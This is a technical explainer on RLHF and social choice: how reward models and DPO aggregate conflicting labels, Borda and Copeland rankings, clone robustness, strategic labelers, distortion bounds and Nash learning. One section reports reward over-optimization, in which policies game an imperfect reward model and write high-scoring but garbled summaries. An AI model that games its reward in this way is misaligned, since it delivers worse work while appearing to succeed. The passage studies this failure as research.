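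Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model, without reinforcement learning. The reference model writes n responses, and the user gets the one with the highest reward. With the two condolences and n = 4, the user gets A unless all four drafts are B, so A appears 94% of the time. That figure is the same whether the labelers split 70 to 30 or 51 to 49, because the selection depends only on which reward is higher.

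*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse. With no penalty, a 51 to 49 split produces a policy that gives only the majority's answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, adds that the loss falls disproportionately on groups underrepresented in the labels. The 2024 paper proposes a different penalty, designed so that the policy writes each response as often as the reward model predicts people would choose it. In the example, the policy would write A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time.

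Whether that is an improvement depends on why the labelers disagreed. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, a chatbot shouldn't assert it half the time. If the 30 labelers simply made a mistake, sharpening 70% to 99.98% is the right result. With the condolences, matching the split at least means the model sometimes gives the religious response. But it chooses between the two responses at random, so a believer would still get the secular one 70% of the time.

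### What the early language models gained

The method worked well on average. Stiennon and colleagues had people compare the models' summaries with summaries written by the Reddit posters themselves. After training on feedback, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) won 61% of the time, while a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries won 43%. Some of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. With length adjusted for, a larger feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters still won about 65% of the time.

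InstructGPT's prompts covered almost anything customers asked for. Labelers preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good responses. On tasks where a response should use only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT added made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. Training also lowered its scores on some standard language tests, but the researchers largely reversed this by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text.

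These models are now historical, but the studies explain why developers adopted the method. The studies are weaker evidence that the method serves people who disagree. An 85% win rate can mean that everyone prefers the new model on 85% of prompts, or that 85% of people prefer it on every prompt and the rest never do. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. They also acknowledge that the model reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

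In both projects, the researchers decided much of what counted as good output before labelers compared anything. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgment, trained labelers to agree with it, and let go of the lowest performers. For InstructGPT, labelers put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The developers' instructions, rather than the labelers' values, therefore determined how to trade these off. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that researchers' labels probably shouldn't be the standard for tasks where people might disagree about the right behavior, and that people from affected groups should help define that behavior.

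### When a higher reward means a worse response

The reward model summarizes the labels only approximately, and enough training against it will produce responses that it scores too highly. In this failure, called over-optimization, the predicted reward keeps rising while the responses get worse.

Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated over-optimization by training a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties. At first labelers liked the summaries better. Then their approval fell while the predicted reward kept rising, and eventually summaries with higher predicted rewards were worse. The over-optimized policy used phrases that scored well whatever the post was about. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summary of a post about a work computer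 also had someone who "stubbornly postponees" something, and both summaries ended in similarly worded pleas for help.

Some of these mistakes are visible before any policy exploits them. In another test, labelers edited summaries to improve them. When the edits made a summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Training on that reward can push a policy toward long summaries even when people would prefer short ones.

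Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in detail. Asking people to judge every policy would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for them. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers fitted smaller reward models to most of those labels. They then trained policies on the smaller models and used the gold model to check the results. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold score follows

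best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results, with separate values for each method. Both curves rise, peak and fall. For best-of-n the peak is at d = a/(2b). Larger reward models and more labels gave higher peaks, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely improved on chance.

Selection partly explains this. If a predicted reward is the true reward plus a random error, the response with the highest prediction tends to have a large error in its favor. But if the errors were well-behaved, the true reward would still rise, only more slowly than the prediction. Gao and colleagues observed it falling, so the errors must be worse on responses the policy produces only after a lot of training, as with the garbled summaries.

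In these experiments, a policy trained with the KL penalty had no better a gold score than one trained without it that had moved the same distance from the starting policy. The penalty made training converge earlier, which had much the same effect as stopping it early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their particular settings. If it holds more widely, β mainly controls how far the policy moves and doesn't improve the policy at a given distance.

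How far it should go depends on the number of labels, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In an idealized model, they proved that the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards between responses (not the logistic function), K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt. Increasing K stops helping once K exceeds the logarithm, which grows very slowly. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by less than 40%.

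They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain achieved. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so that experiment barely distinguishes the two, but the predicted curve fitted better for the larger reward models. Curves that grow in proportion to the number of labels, or to its square root, fitted much worse, which shows that more labels bring diminishing returns.

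Each of these experiments uses a single gold model as the judge. Even when Aouad and colleagues made the labels noisy, so that about a third of them contradicted the gold model, they generated the noise by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to one set of rewards. Over-optimization here means drifting away from what the gold model rewards. A policy could avoid it completely and still write A 99.98% of the time for a population that is split 70 to 30. Better reward models and more labels reduce over-optimization, but they don't reduce the sharpening, which happens even when the reward model is exactly right.

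### Training without a separate reward model

The formula for the best policy also offers a shortcut, known as direct preference optimization (DPO). The usual pipeline goes from labels to a reward, and then from the reward to a policy. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula works in the other direction as well. Any policy is the best one for some reward, namely

r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · ln Z(x)

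Z(x) would be very expensive to compute, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. It is the same kind of constant that comparisons could never determine in the first place. The loss for one label becomes

loss = −ln σ( β · ln(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · ln(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

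with y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one, as before. This is the reward model's loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of the rewards. A developer can train the policy on the labels directly, with no reward model, no value function and no need for the policy to write anything during training.

Each label makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it has more weight the more it contradicts the policy's current implied reward. In the 70 to 30 example, the 30% who disagree keep the gap from growing past 0.85, as they do for a reward model. Here the gap is in implied reward, which is β times the change in log odds from the reference model. If β is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to write either response, a policy with that gap writes A 99.98% of the time, as before.

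Many datasets have only one label per pair, so no opposing label limits the gap between the two responses. Training then keeps making the rejected response less likely, whatever the value of β, until something else stops it. If a religious condolence lost its only comparison, the preferences of people who would have chosen it don't affect training unless labels on similar prompts reflect them.

DPO performed well in the first tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

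Leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward. The policies improved and then got worse, and the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning also described this pattern. Smaller models and those with a tighter KL limit relied more on simple features such as length.

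DPO depends even more directly on the reference model, because its implied reward is a ratio with the reference model's probability in the denominator. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that this reward is undefined for a response the reference model never writes, and unreliable for one it writes very rarely. If the reference model rarely offers a religious condolence, the implied reward is least reliable for the response the minority wanted.

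## Proofs about what a single reward does with conflicting labels

Fitting a reward model and training with DPO both minimize the Bradley-Terry loss, so the rewards that minimize it determine what happens when labelers disagree. With three or more responses, there may be no rewards that reproduce every split between labelers. A short proof shows that, under ideal conditions, the best fit still ranks the responses by Borda score, which is each response's average share of wins.

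### The Borda theorem

Take one prompt with n candidate responses. Suppose the developer knows p(y, z), the exact share of people who prefer y to z, for every pair. Suppose also that every pair counts equally and that the developer can give each response any reward at all. The loss is then

L = −Σ p(y, z) · ln σ(r(y) − r(z))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses.

The first step of the proof is to find where the loss stops falling. Raising r(y) a little changes the loss at the rate

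Σ [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z)]

where the sum now runs over y's rivals z. At the minimum this rate is zero for every response, so

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ p(y, z)

Dividing both sides by n − 1 turns the right side into y's Borda score and the left side into the average win rate that the rewards predict for y. So the best rewards predict every response's average win rate correctly, even though they can be wrong about individual pairs.

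The second step is to show that a higher average win rate goes with a higher reward. Adding ½ to both sides of the last equation, as if y also competed against itself and tied, turns the left side into f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all n candidates. The function f is the same for every response and increases with t, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

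According to the 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues, Ernst Zermelo found the equation in the first step in 1929, in work on tournament results, and Bradley and Terry later found it independently, as did Ford. They all assumed that the win rates came from a Bradley-Terry model. Anderson and colleagues came closest to the modern theorem in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF in 2023, with win rates that come from people who value different things. The small penalty they put on large rewards doesn't change the ranking.

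In real training, the exact shares aren't known and the reward for each response can't be chosen freely. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem by fitting rewards to simulated labels, where the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at the number itself. From 0.8 up, half of the people valued it at twice the number and the other half at zero. The average value therefore rises all the way to 1, but the Borda score drops sharply at 0.8, where half of the people start to rank the option at the bottom. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda score, so the theorem is a good guide, at least in a problem this simple.

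### A compromise that beats the majority's favorite

Suppose 100 labelers compare three replies to the grieving user. A says that death is a natural part of life, B offers sympathy without taking a view, and C offers a prayer. Sixty labelers rank them A, B, C, from best to worst. The other forty rank them B, C, A, because they would rather hear a prayer than be told that death is natural.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Best-fitting reward |
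|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

A is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of its rivals. B still gets the highest reward, because everybody prefers it to C. The rewards imply that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do. Policy training then exaggerates the error. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that is equally likely to write any of the three, the best policy writes B about 95% of the time.

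Removing C leaves only the 60 to 40 contest between A and B, which A wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a smaller example of the same pattern, in which five people choose a color. Three of them like blue best, but red gets the highest Borda score. The paper calls this result counterintuitive and not necessarily a good reflection of the group's preferences.

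B does have an advantage, though, because it is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of forty people. A chatbot that talks to grieving strangers might do well to prefer the reply that no group strongly objects to. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as rewarding broad acceptability over depth of support, and they repeat the standard complaint that it can favor bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason why chatbots can feel like "the safe average", in addition to any deliberate safety training.

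The compromise works better for some subjects than others. For condolences, B seems defensible. But suppose the prompt is a factual question, A is the correct answer, B is a vague one and C is wrong. Sixty labelers know the answer and rank them A, B, C. The other forty suspect that C is right but aren't sure, so they rank them B, C, A. The arithmetic is the same as before, so the chatbot learns to give the vague answer.

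The role of C is harder to defend. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) sets out the conditions behind Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem. One of them is that a group's choice between A and B should depend only on how its members rank A and B. Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options meets all of his conditions unless one person decides everything, so violating this one does not by itself discredit a rule. But an election has an official list of candidates, while in RLHF the candidates are whatever responses a language model happened to write. If labelers see some responses more often than others, the Borda score becomes an average weighted by those frequencies, and B beats A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the candidates. Changing the model that writes the responses could therefore reverse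 the result even if people's preferences stayed the same.

### Strength of feeling

The Borda score also ignores how much people care. Take the college-admissions chatbot of Siththaranjan and colleagues, and suppose that 80% of its users lose 1 unit of value when it tells them about grants for poorer students, while the other 20% gain 10. On average, mentioning the grants is worth

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2

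but only 20% of labels favor it. The reward for mentioning the grants comes out 1.39 lower than the reward for leaving them out. It would be exactly as low if the poorer students gained 10,000.

This assumes that labelers always pick the response they value more. If they sometimes pick the other one, the labels partly reflect how strong their preferences are, because people choose more consistently when more is at stake. With a choice sharpness η of 1, about 42% of labels would favor mentioning the grants. With η at 0.1, the richer students would pick almost at random and the share would be 53%. The chatbot would then learn to mention the grants, which is the better result, even though the labelers were less careful.

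Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches average utility if people's deviations from each response's average valuation follow the same distribution for every response and are independent between responses. These deviations must also include small differences, which rules out some odd cases. Suppose A has a higher average utility than B. A does at least as well as B against any third response, because its valuations have the same spread around a higher average. A also beats B more than half the time. A's Borda score is therefore higher.

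Ordinary mistakes can fit this condition reasonably well. If every labeler misjudges every response by a random amount of about the same size, the errors average out. Differences in values usually violate it. In the grant example, everyone is indifferent to an answer that leaves the grants out, so its deviations are all zero, while an answer that mentions them has deviations of −2.2 for most users and +8.8 for the rest. The deviations also aren't independent, since a believer who values one religious condolence more than average will probably value the next one more too.

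It is tempting to blame the majority for the failure, but majorities can side with average utility on every pair and the ranking can still be wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options:

- Option a is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest.
- Option b is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, all of whom get nothing from a.
- Option c is worth 2 to everyone.

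The average values of a, b and c are 6, 2.8 and 2. Most people prefer a to b, a to c, and b to c, in line with the averages. But the Borda scores are 0.6 for a and 0.65 for b, so b gets the highest reward even though its average value is less than half of a's.

Using average utility instead would have its own danger. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda score is in effect an average of percentiles. It replaces the value each person places on a response with the response's position in that person's ranking, and a response can't rise above first place however strongly somebody feels. This is why the poorer students lose out, but it also limits the influence of fanatics. Suppose the 20% gain 10 units from a chatbot that insults a rival religion, and the other 80% find this only mildly unpleasant. The average utility is again +1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to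 the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and they propose learning a range of values for each response so that developers can at least see where such cases arise. The numbers alone can't distinguish the two cases, so somebody has to judge that needing money for college is a better reason to favor a response than enjoying the insult.

### Majority votes before training

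Developers commonly reduce several labels to a majority vote before training, which changes the voting rule. After the vote, the share of labels favoring one response over another is always 0 or 1, so a response's average win rate is the fraction of its rivals that it beats by majority. The Borda theorem still applies to the altered data, but the resulting ranking orders responses by the number of head-to-head majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule.

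In the condolence example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the Copeland rule picks A, with or without C. A developer who thinks the majority's favorite should win might welcome the extra step. But the vote also discards the size of every majority, and with it any sign that forty people can't stand A. For the college-admissions chatbot, it turns an 80 to 20 split against the grants into a unanimous one, so no opposing labels remain to hold the reward gap at 1.39.

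Something similar can happen without a vote. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a 2025 proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majorities and picks a Condorcet winner if a single labeler judges each comparison. One label per pair also makes every recorded share 0 or 1. Many datasets look more like this than like the exact shares in the Borda theorem, although one person's label is a poor guide to what most people would choose for that pair.

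Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a developer could choose the rule deliberately, by first training a network to predict the share of people who prefer one response to another and then deciding how to combine the shares. The Borda and Copeland rules need only these shares, but some other rules need more information. Among rules that give points for each place in a person's ranking, only Borda can be computed from pairwise shares, so a developer can't use them to work out which response the most people rank first.

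### Near-duplicate responses

Language models tend to write the same answer many times in slightly different words. In the condolence example, suppose the candidates include three extra paraphrases of A, and people are evenly divided between any two paraphrases. Each version of A now has a Borda score of 0.54 and B has 0.52, so A takes the lead. Three extra paraphrases of B would also put A ahead, so B can lose because the model wrote it too often. In both cases, B loses its lead because that lead came from comparisons with C, which are a smaller share of the total once the paraphrases are added.

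Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn this into a formal requirement. When a developer adds a response that is almost identical to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same reward, and the rewards of the existing responses should barely change. They prove that standard Bradley-Terry fitting does not meet this requirement, even when the exact share of people who prefer each response is known for every pair.

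As a remedy, Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by its uniqueness. They represent responses as points in a space, with similar texts close together, and a response's weight is the portion of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. For example, suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, and three responses sit at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the last response is added at (0.9,1), the copy gets a weight of about 0.40 and the original falls to about 0.03, while the other two drop slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues prove that rewards fitted with these weights pass the test, provided that people's valuations change smoothly between similar texts.

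They also tried it on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of labelers, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard fitting, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward at first, but descriptions about art had the highest after the researchers added near-copies to the data. With the weights, the averages for all three topics stayed roughly the same.

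The case study shows that the problem can appear in a trained network, where each response was compared only once. As Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show how common the problem is, and real descriptions of Paris may not divide so neatly by topic. The method also depends on a good measure of similarity. Two condolences that differ only in the word "God" might sit very close together, even though labelers disagree about them. Even with a perfect measure, the weights only make the outcome stable. If the three condolences started with equal weights, B would still beat A however many paraphrases the model wrote.

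### A unanimous preference overruled

If everyone prefers response A to response B, a reward model that can give each response any reward will rank A above B. Anyone who prefers B to a third response must also prefer A to that response, so A has the higher Borda score. This guarantee can fail when the rewards have to follow a formula, as they do in any network that scores unseen responses.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for linear rewards, which are weighted sums of a response's features. A version of their construction uses two features, directness and warmth. Response a scores 2 for directness and 1 for warmth, b scores 1 on both, and c scores 0 on both. Each response has a near-copy that is very slightly less direct, and the copy of c is also warmer by half that amount.

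Sixty people like directness but care four times as much about warmth. The other forty only want less directness. The copy of c is warmer and less direct than c, so everyone prefers it. For the sixty, the added warmth outweighs the lost directness.

One set of weights is now fit to all the comparisons. Most of them are between a, b and c or their copies, which the sixty rank a, b, c and the forty rank c, b, a. The best fit spaces the three equally, about 0.27 apart. Their directness scores are 2, 1 and 0, so directness alone can produce this spacing. It gets a weight of about 0.27, and warmth gets about zero. The learned reward is therefore lower for the copy of c because the copy is less direct, and the copy's warmth does not make up for this. The copy ranks below c, although all 100 people prefer the copy.

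Ge and colleagues show that this can happen with a broad family of loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry loss, even if every labeler supplies a complete ranking and a linear reward could represent each labeler perfectly. More labels from the same people would not help. Training on majority votes makes the rewards follow the majority's ranking whenever one exists and a linear reward can produce it. But Ge and colleagues prove that no linear method based only on the majority's choice between each pair of responses can guarantee that one response ranks above another when every labeler prefers it.

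They therefore designed a different rule. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the response with the most majority wins among those that a linear reward could put in that place, and it never contradicts a unanimous preference. A computer can do this in reasonable time, but the developer has to know which preferences are unanimous and which response in each pair the majority prefers. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another algorithm for linear rewards. On simulated and real data, it violated unanimous and majority preferences less often than the linear Bradley-Terry model did. How to run it efficiently on many responses is still an open question.

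A linear reward corresponds to training only the last layer of a network. Developers usually train the other layers too, which makes the reward more flexible, but Halpern and colleagues report that *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) extends the failure to richer kinds of reward. The theorem establishes only that such cases exist. In the proof's example, the two responses ranked in the wrong order are almost identical, so hardly anyone would be worse off. The cause is more worrying, since the reward gives no weight to a quality that matters a great deal to most people, just because the responses being compared happened not to need it.

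### Labelers who misreport

All of these results assume that labels are honest. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda rule has long been known to reward dishonesty. In the condolence example, the sixty people who want A can see that B is winning. If 21 of them falsely claim to prefer C to B, but still answer honestly about A, B's Borda score drops from 0.7 to 0.595 and A wins with 0.6.

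Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied this problem for methods that fit a separate reward to each labeler and then look for the best policy for the group. They call a method strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Their simplest counterexample has two labelers and two responses. The first labeler values only quality 1, and the second values only quality 2. Response a has 0.5 units of each quality, while response b has 0.75 units of quality 1 and none of quality 2. With honest labels, a wins by 1 to 0.75 in total value, and the first labeler gets 0.5. If the first labeler pretends to dislike quality 2 as much as they like quality 1, the totals become 0.5 for a and 0.75 for b, so b wins and the first labeler gets 0.75.

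In the worst case, one dishonest labeler can do far more damage than this. Suppose everyone else mildly likes response a, and response b has a lot of some quality that nobody cares about. A single labeler who pretends to care strongly about that quality can outweigh everyone else combined, so the group gets b, which is worth almost nothing to it.

Methods that rule out such tricks can lose much of the achievable value. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a voting rule allows three or more possible winners and is strategyproof, meaning nobody can ever gain by lying, then it always picks one particular voter's favorite. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a similar limit for RLHF. With k labelers, any strategyproof method must in some cases achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total value. For a team of 40, about the size of InstructGPT's, that limit would be 2.5%.

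The bound covers every possible combination of preferences, so better guarantees can be possible under extra assumptions. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of the labelers' weights for each feature, with some caution about features with little data. A labeler who is above the median can't move it by exaggerating. In their analysis, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler. With enough labelers and enough comparisons from each, the policy also approaches the best one for the group.

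Those guarantees assume that the policy can adjust every feature of its responses independently. This is unlikely for text, because more detail usually means more length. They also require the median labeler to be close to the average one. In the grant example, the median user loses 1 unit from hearing about the grants, so the median rule would leave them out too, even though users gain 1.2 units on average. The rule resists exaggeration, but it also ignores people who have real reasons to feel strongly.

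Other researchers propose instead to pay labelers in ways that make honesty worthwhile, which *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes as a recent line of work. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical.

More reassuringly, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, in its model, RLHF comes close to a strategyproof rule when labelers always pick the response they prefer. That rule is a form of voting by issues, in which people settle each question separately. Labelers can manipulate the outcome by misstating how strongly they lean, but they have little room to do so if they are decisive. The result doesn't cover the example of the three condolences, where false labels about C decide whether A or B wins even if no labeler ever wavers.

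How much this matters depends on who the labelers are. A contractor who sees unrelated prompts has little reason to lie and little idea which lie would help. Users who rate a chatbot's political answers have a clearer motive to lie and can coordinate.

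## Proofs about what comparisons leave out

The Borda theorem describes what one method does with comparisons. A better method might learn more from the same labels, but only up to a limit, because two populations can produce identical labels and still differ on which response is better for them on average.

### Different people, identical labels

Suppose 70% of people prefer response A by 1 unit of value, and 30% prefer B by 1 unit. On average, A is better by

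0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4

In a second population the shares are the same, but the 30% feel ten times as strongly. A's average advantage becomes

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3

so B is better. If everybody picks the response they value more, 70% of labels favor A in both populations. A developer with anonymous comparisons has the same data either way, so no algorithm can choose A for the first population and B for the second, however many labels it gets.

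Real labelers don't always pick the same option, so their labels carry some information about how strongly they feel, but not enough to determine which option is better on average. Suppose choice sharpness is 1. In one population, everyone picks A 55% of the time, which means that A is worth 0.2 units more to each of them. In another, 90% of people pick A 61% of the time, and the other 10% pick B 99% of the time. In both populations 55% of labels favor A, but in the second B is slightly better on average, because the 10% prefer it by 4.6 units and everyone else prefers A by less than half a unit.

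Halpern and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey that comparisons would reveal average utility if the chance of picking A over B rose in a straight line with the gap in value between them. But the chance follows a logistic curve, which flattens as the gap grows. Widening the gap from 0 to 1 raises the chance by 23 percentage points, while widening it from 4 to 5 raises it by about one.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove a more general version. They take any population, shrink it to a hundredth of its size, multiply everyone's utilities by 100, and fill the empty places with people who don't care which response they get. Average utilities stay the same, but at least 99% of the labels are coin flips. With larger multipliers, the labels become almost indistinguishable from pure noise, whichever response has the higher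 average utility. So no algorithm can be guaranteed to rank responses by average utility more reliably than guessing.

A developer might have a different goal, such as helping the worst-off user as much as possible. Comparisons are even less suited to that, because they don't determine the zero point of each person's utility. Shirali and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's utilities don't depend on these unknown zero points. They consider the plain average the natural choice among such sums.

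### How much a method can lose

A method that can't always find the best response may still come close. Gölz and colleagues measure how close with a quantity they call distortion. Each person's utility for each response lies between 0 and 1, and a method's distortion is the ratio

best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves

for the population where this ratio is worst. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 2 means that the method can end up with half of what was achievable. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with that person's own utilities, and that everyone has the same choice sharpness η. They also let the number of labels grow without limit, so none of the loss comes from a shortage of data.

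If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

η / (4σ(η) − 2)

which is roughly η/2 when η is large. The proof uses a population in which every pair of responses splits evenly. Suppose labelers pick a response worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time, so that η is about 4.6. About 2.3% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The other 97.7% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.01. The small group is consistent and the large group is nearly indifferent, so the two cancel out in every comparison. The special response is worth 2.34 times as much on average as any other, but nothing in the labels marks it out. If there are many responses, a guess will almost always miss it.

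The table lists this limit next to the guarantee that Gölz and colleagues prove for RLHF when nothing keeps the policy close to a reference model.

| Choice sharpness η | Chance of picking a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Best guarantee for any method | Proven guarantee for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.49 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

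RLHF's true distortion may be lower than the value in the last column, but for large η it is at least about η, which is twice the lowest distortion possible. More reliable labelers make every guarantee worse, because their choices reveal less about how strongly they prefer one option to another.

### When the policy has to stay near the reference model

RLHF can do far worse once a KL limit applies. Suppose η is again 4.6 and 100 people judge three responses, A, B and C. Of these people, 96 value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other four value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. A's average utility is 0.21 and B's is 0.04, and A wins about 70% of direct comparisons with B. But suppose C appears in the labeled data several hundred times as often as A or B. Nearly all the evidence about A and B then comes from comparisons with C, where B wins 4.9% of the time and A wins 4.6%, so B gets a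 higher reward than A.

This does no harm if the policy can write C, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. But if the reference model almost never writes C, the KL limit keeps the policy from writing it often. A limit of ln 2 still lets the policy move freely between A and B, so it ends up writing B and gets about a fifth of the utility it could have had. Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this the loss can grow exponentially with η. If the two responses in a comparison aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound. In their analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

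The example needs a big mismatch between the responses people label and those the reference model writes. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study that mismatch in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, using a version of RLHF that clips rewards. In the subtitle, they defend RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". One of them, Nika Haghtalab, also worked on the original result. The mismatch was probably modest for InstructGPT, whose labelers mostly compared responses from models much like its reference model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when there is no mismatch.

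They also apply their results to Arena, whose leaderboard fits a single Bradley-Terry model to everyone's votes. Arena shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often than others, and uneven pairing like this can remove the guarantee.

### A majority cycle and a lottery

Gölz and colleagues prove that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, attains the best possible guarantee, with or without a KL limit. It is easiest to understand through a case where majorities contradict one another. Three replies to the grieving user offer help with the funeral arrangements (A), a chance to talk (B) and a prayer (C). Suppose that 100 people rank them as follows:

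- 40 people rank them A, B, C.
- 35 people rank them B, C, A.
- 25 people rank them C, A, B.

In an example with 100 people and three replies, A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever reply the chatbot favors, most people prefer some other reply. A reward model can't represent this cycle, and it ranks B first, with a Borda score of 0.55, although 65 people prefer A to B.

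Nash learning treats the choice as a game between two policies. Each writes a reply, and the winner is the one whose reply a randomly chosen person would prefer. Training looks for the policy whose win rate against its toughest opponent is as high as possible. A policy that always writes B loses 65% of the time to one that always writes A. The answer here is a lottery that gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Against an opponent who always writes A, this lottery ties when it also draws A, wins 35% of the time with B and wins 60% of the time with C:

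0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.5

The result is also 0.5 against B and against C, so no opponent can beat it. Voting theorists call this a maximal lottery. Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Fishburn developed it in the 1980s. A chatbot's possible replies are endless, so developers approximate the lottery through self-play, in which the policy trains against opponents built from versions of itself.

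The proof that this method attains the best guarantee is short. Write U for average utility, and ℓ for (σ(η) − ½)/η, which is the slope of a straight line from the middle of the logistic curve to its value at the largest possible gap. The curve is steepest in the middle, where its slope is ¼. From these two slopes, Gölz and colleagues derive an inequality for any two responses x and y:

P(x beats y) − ½ ≤ η · (¼ · U(x) − ℓ · U(y))

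The inequality also holds on average when two policies write the responses. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every policy the KL limit allows, including the one with the highest average utility. If x comes from the Nash policy and y from that best policy, the left side is at least zero, so the best policy's average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's. This factor equals the limit for all methods. The corresponding proof for RLHF has to use the inequality twice, so its guarantee is the square of that factor.

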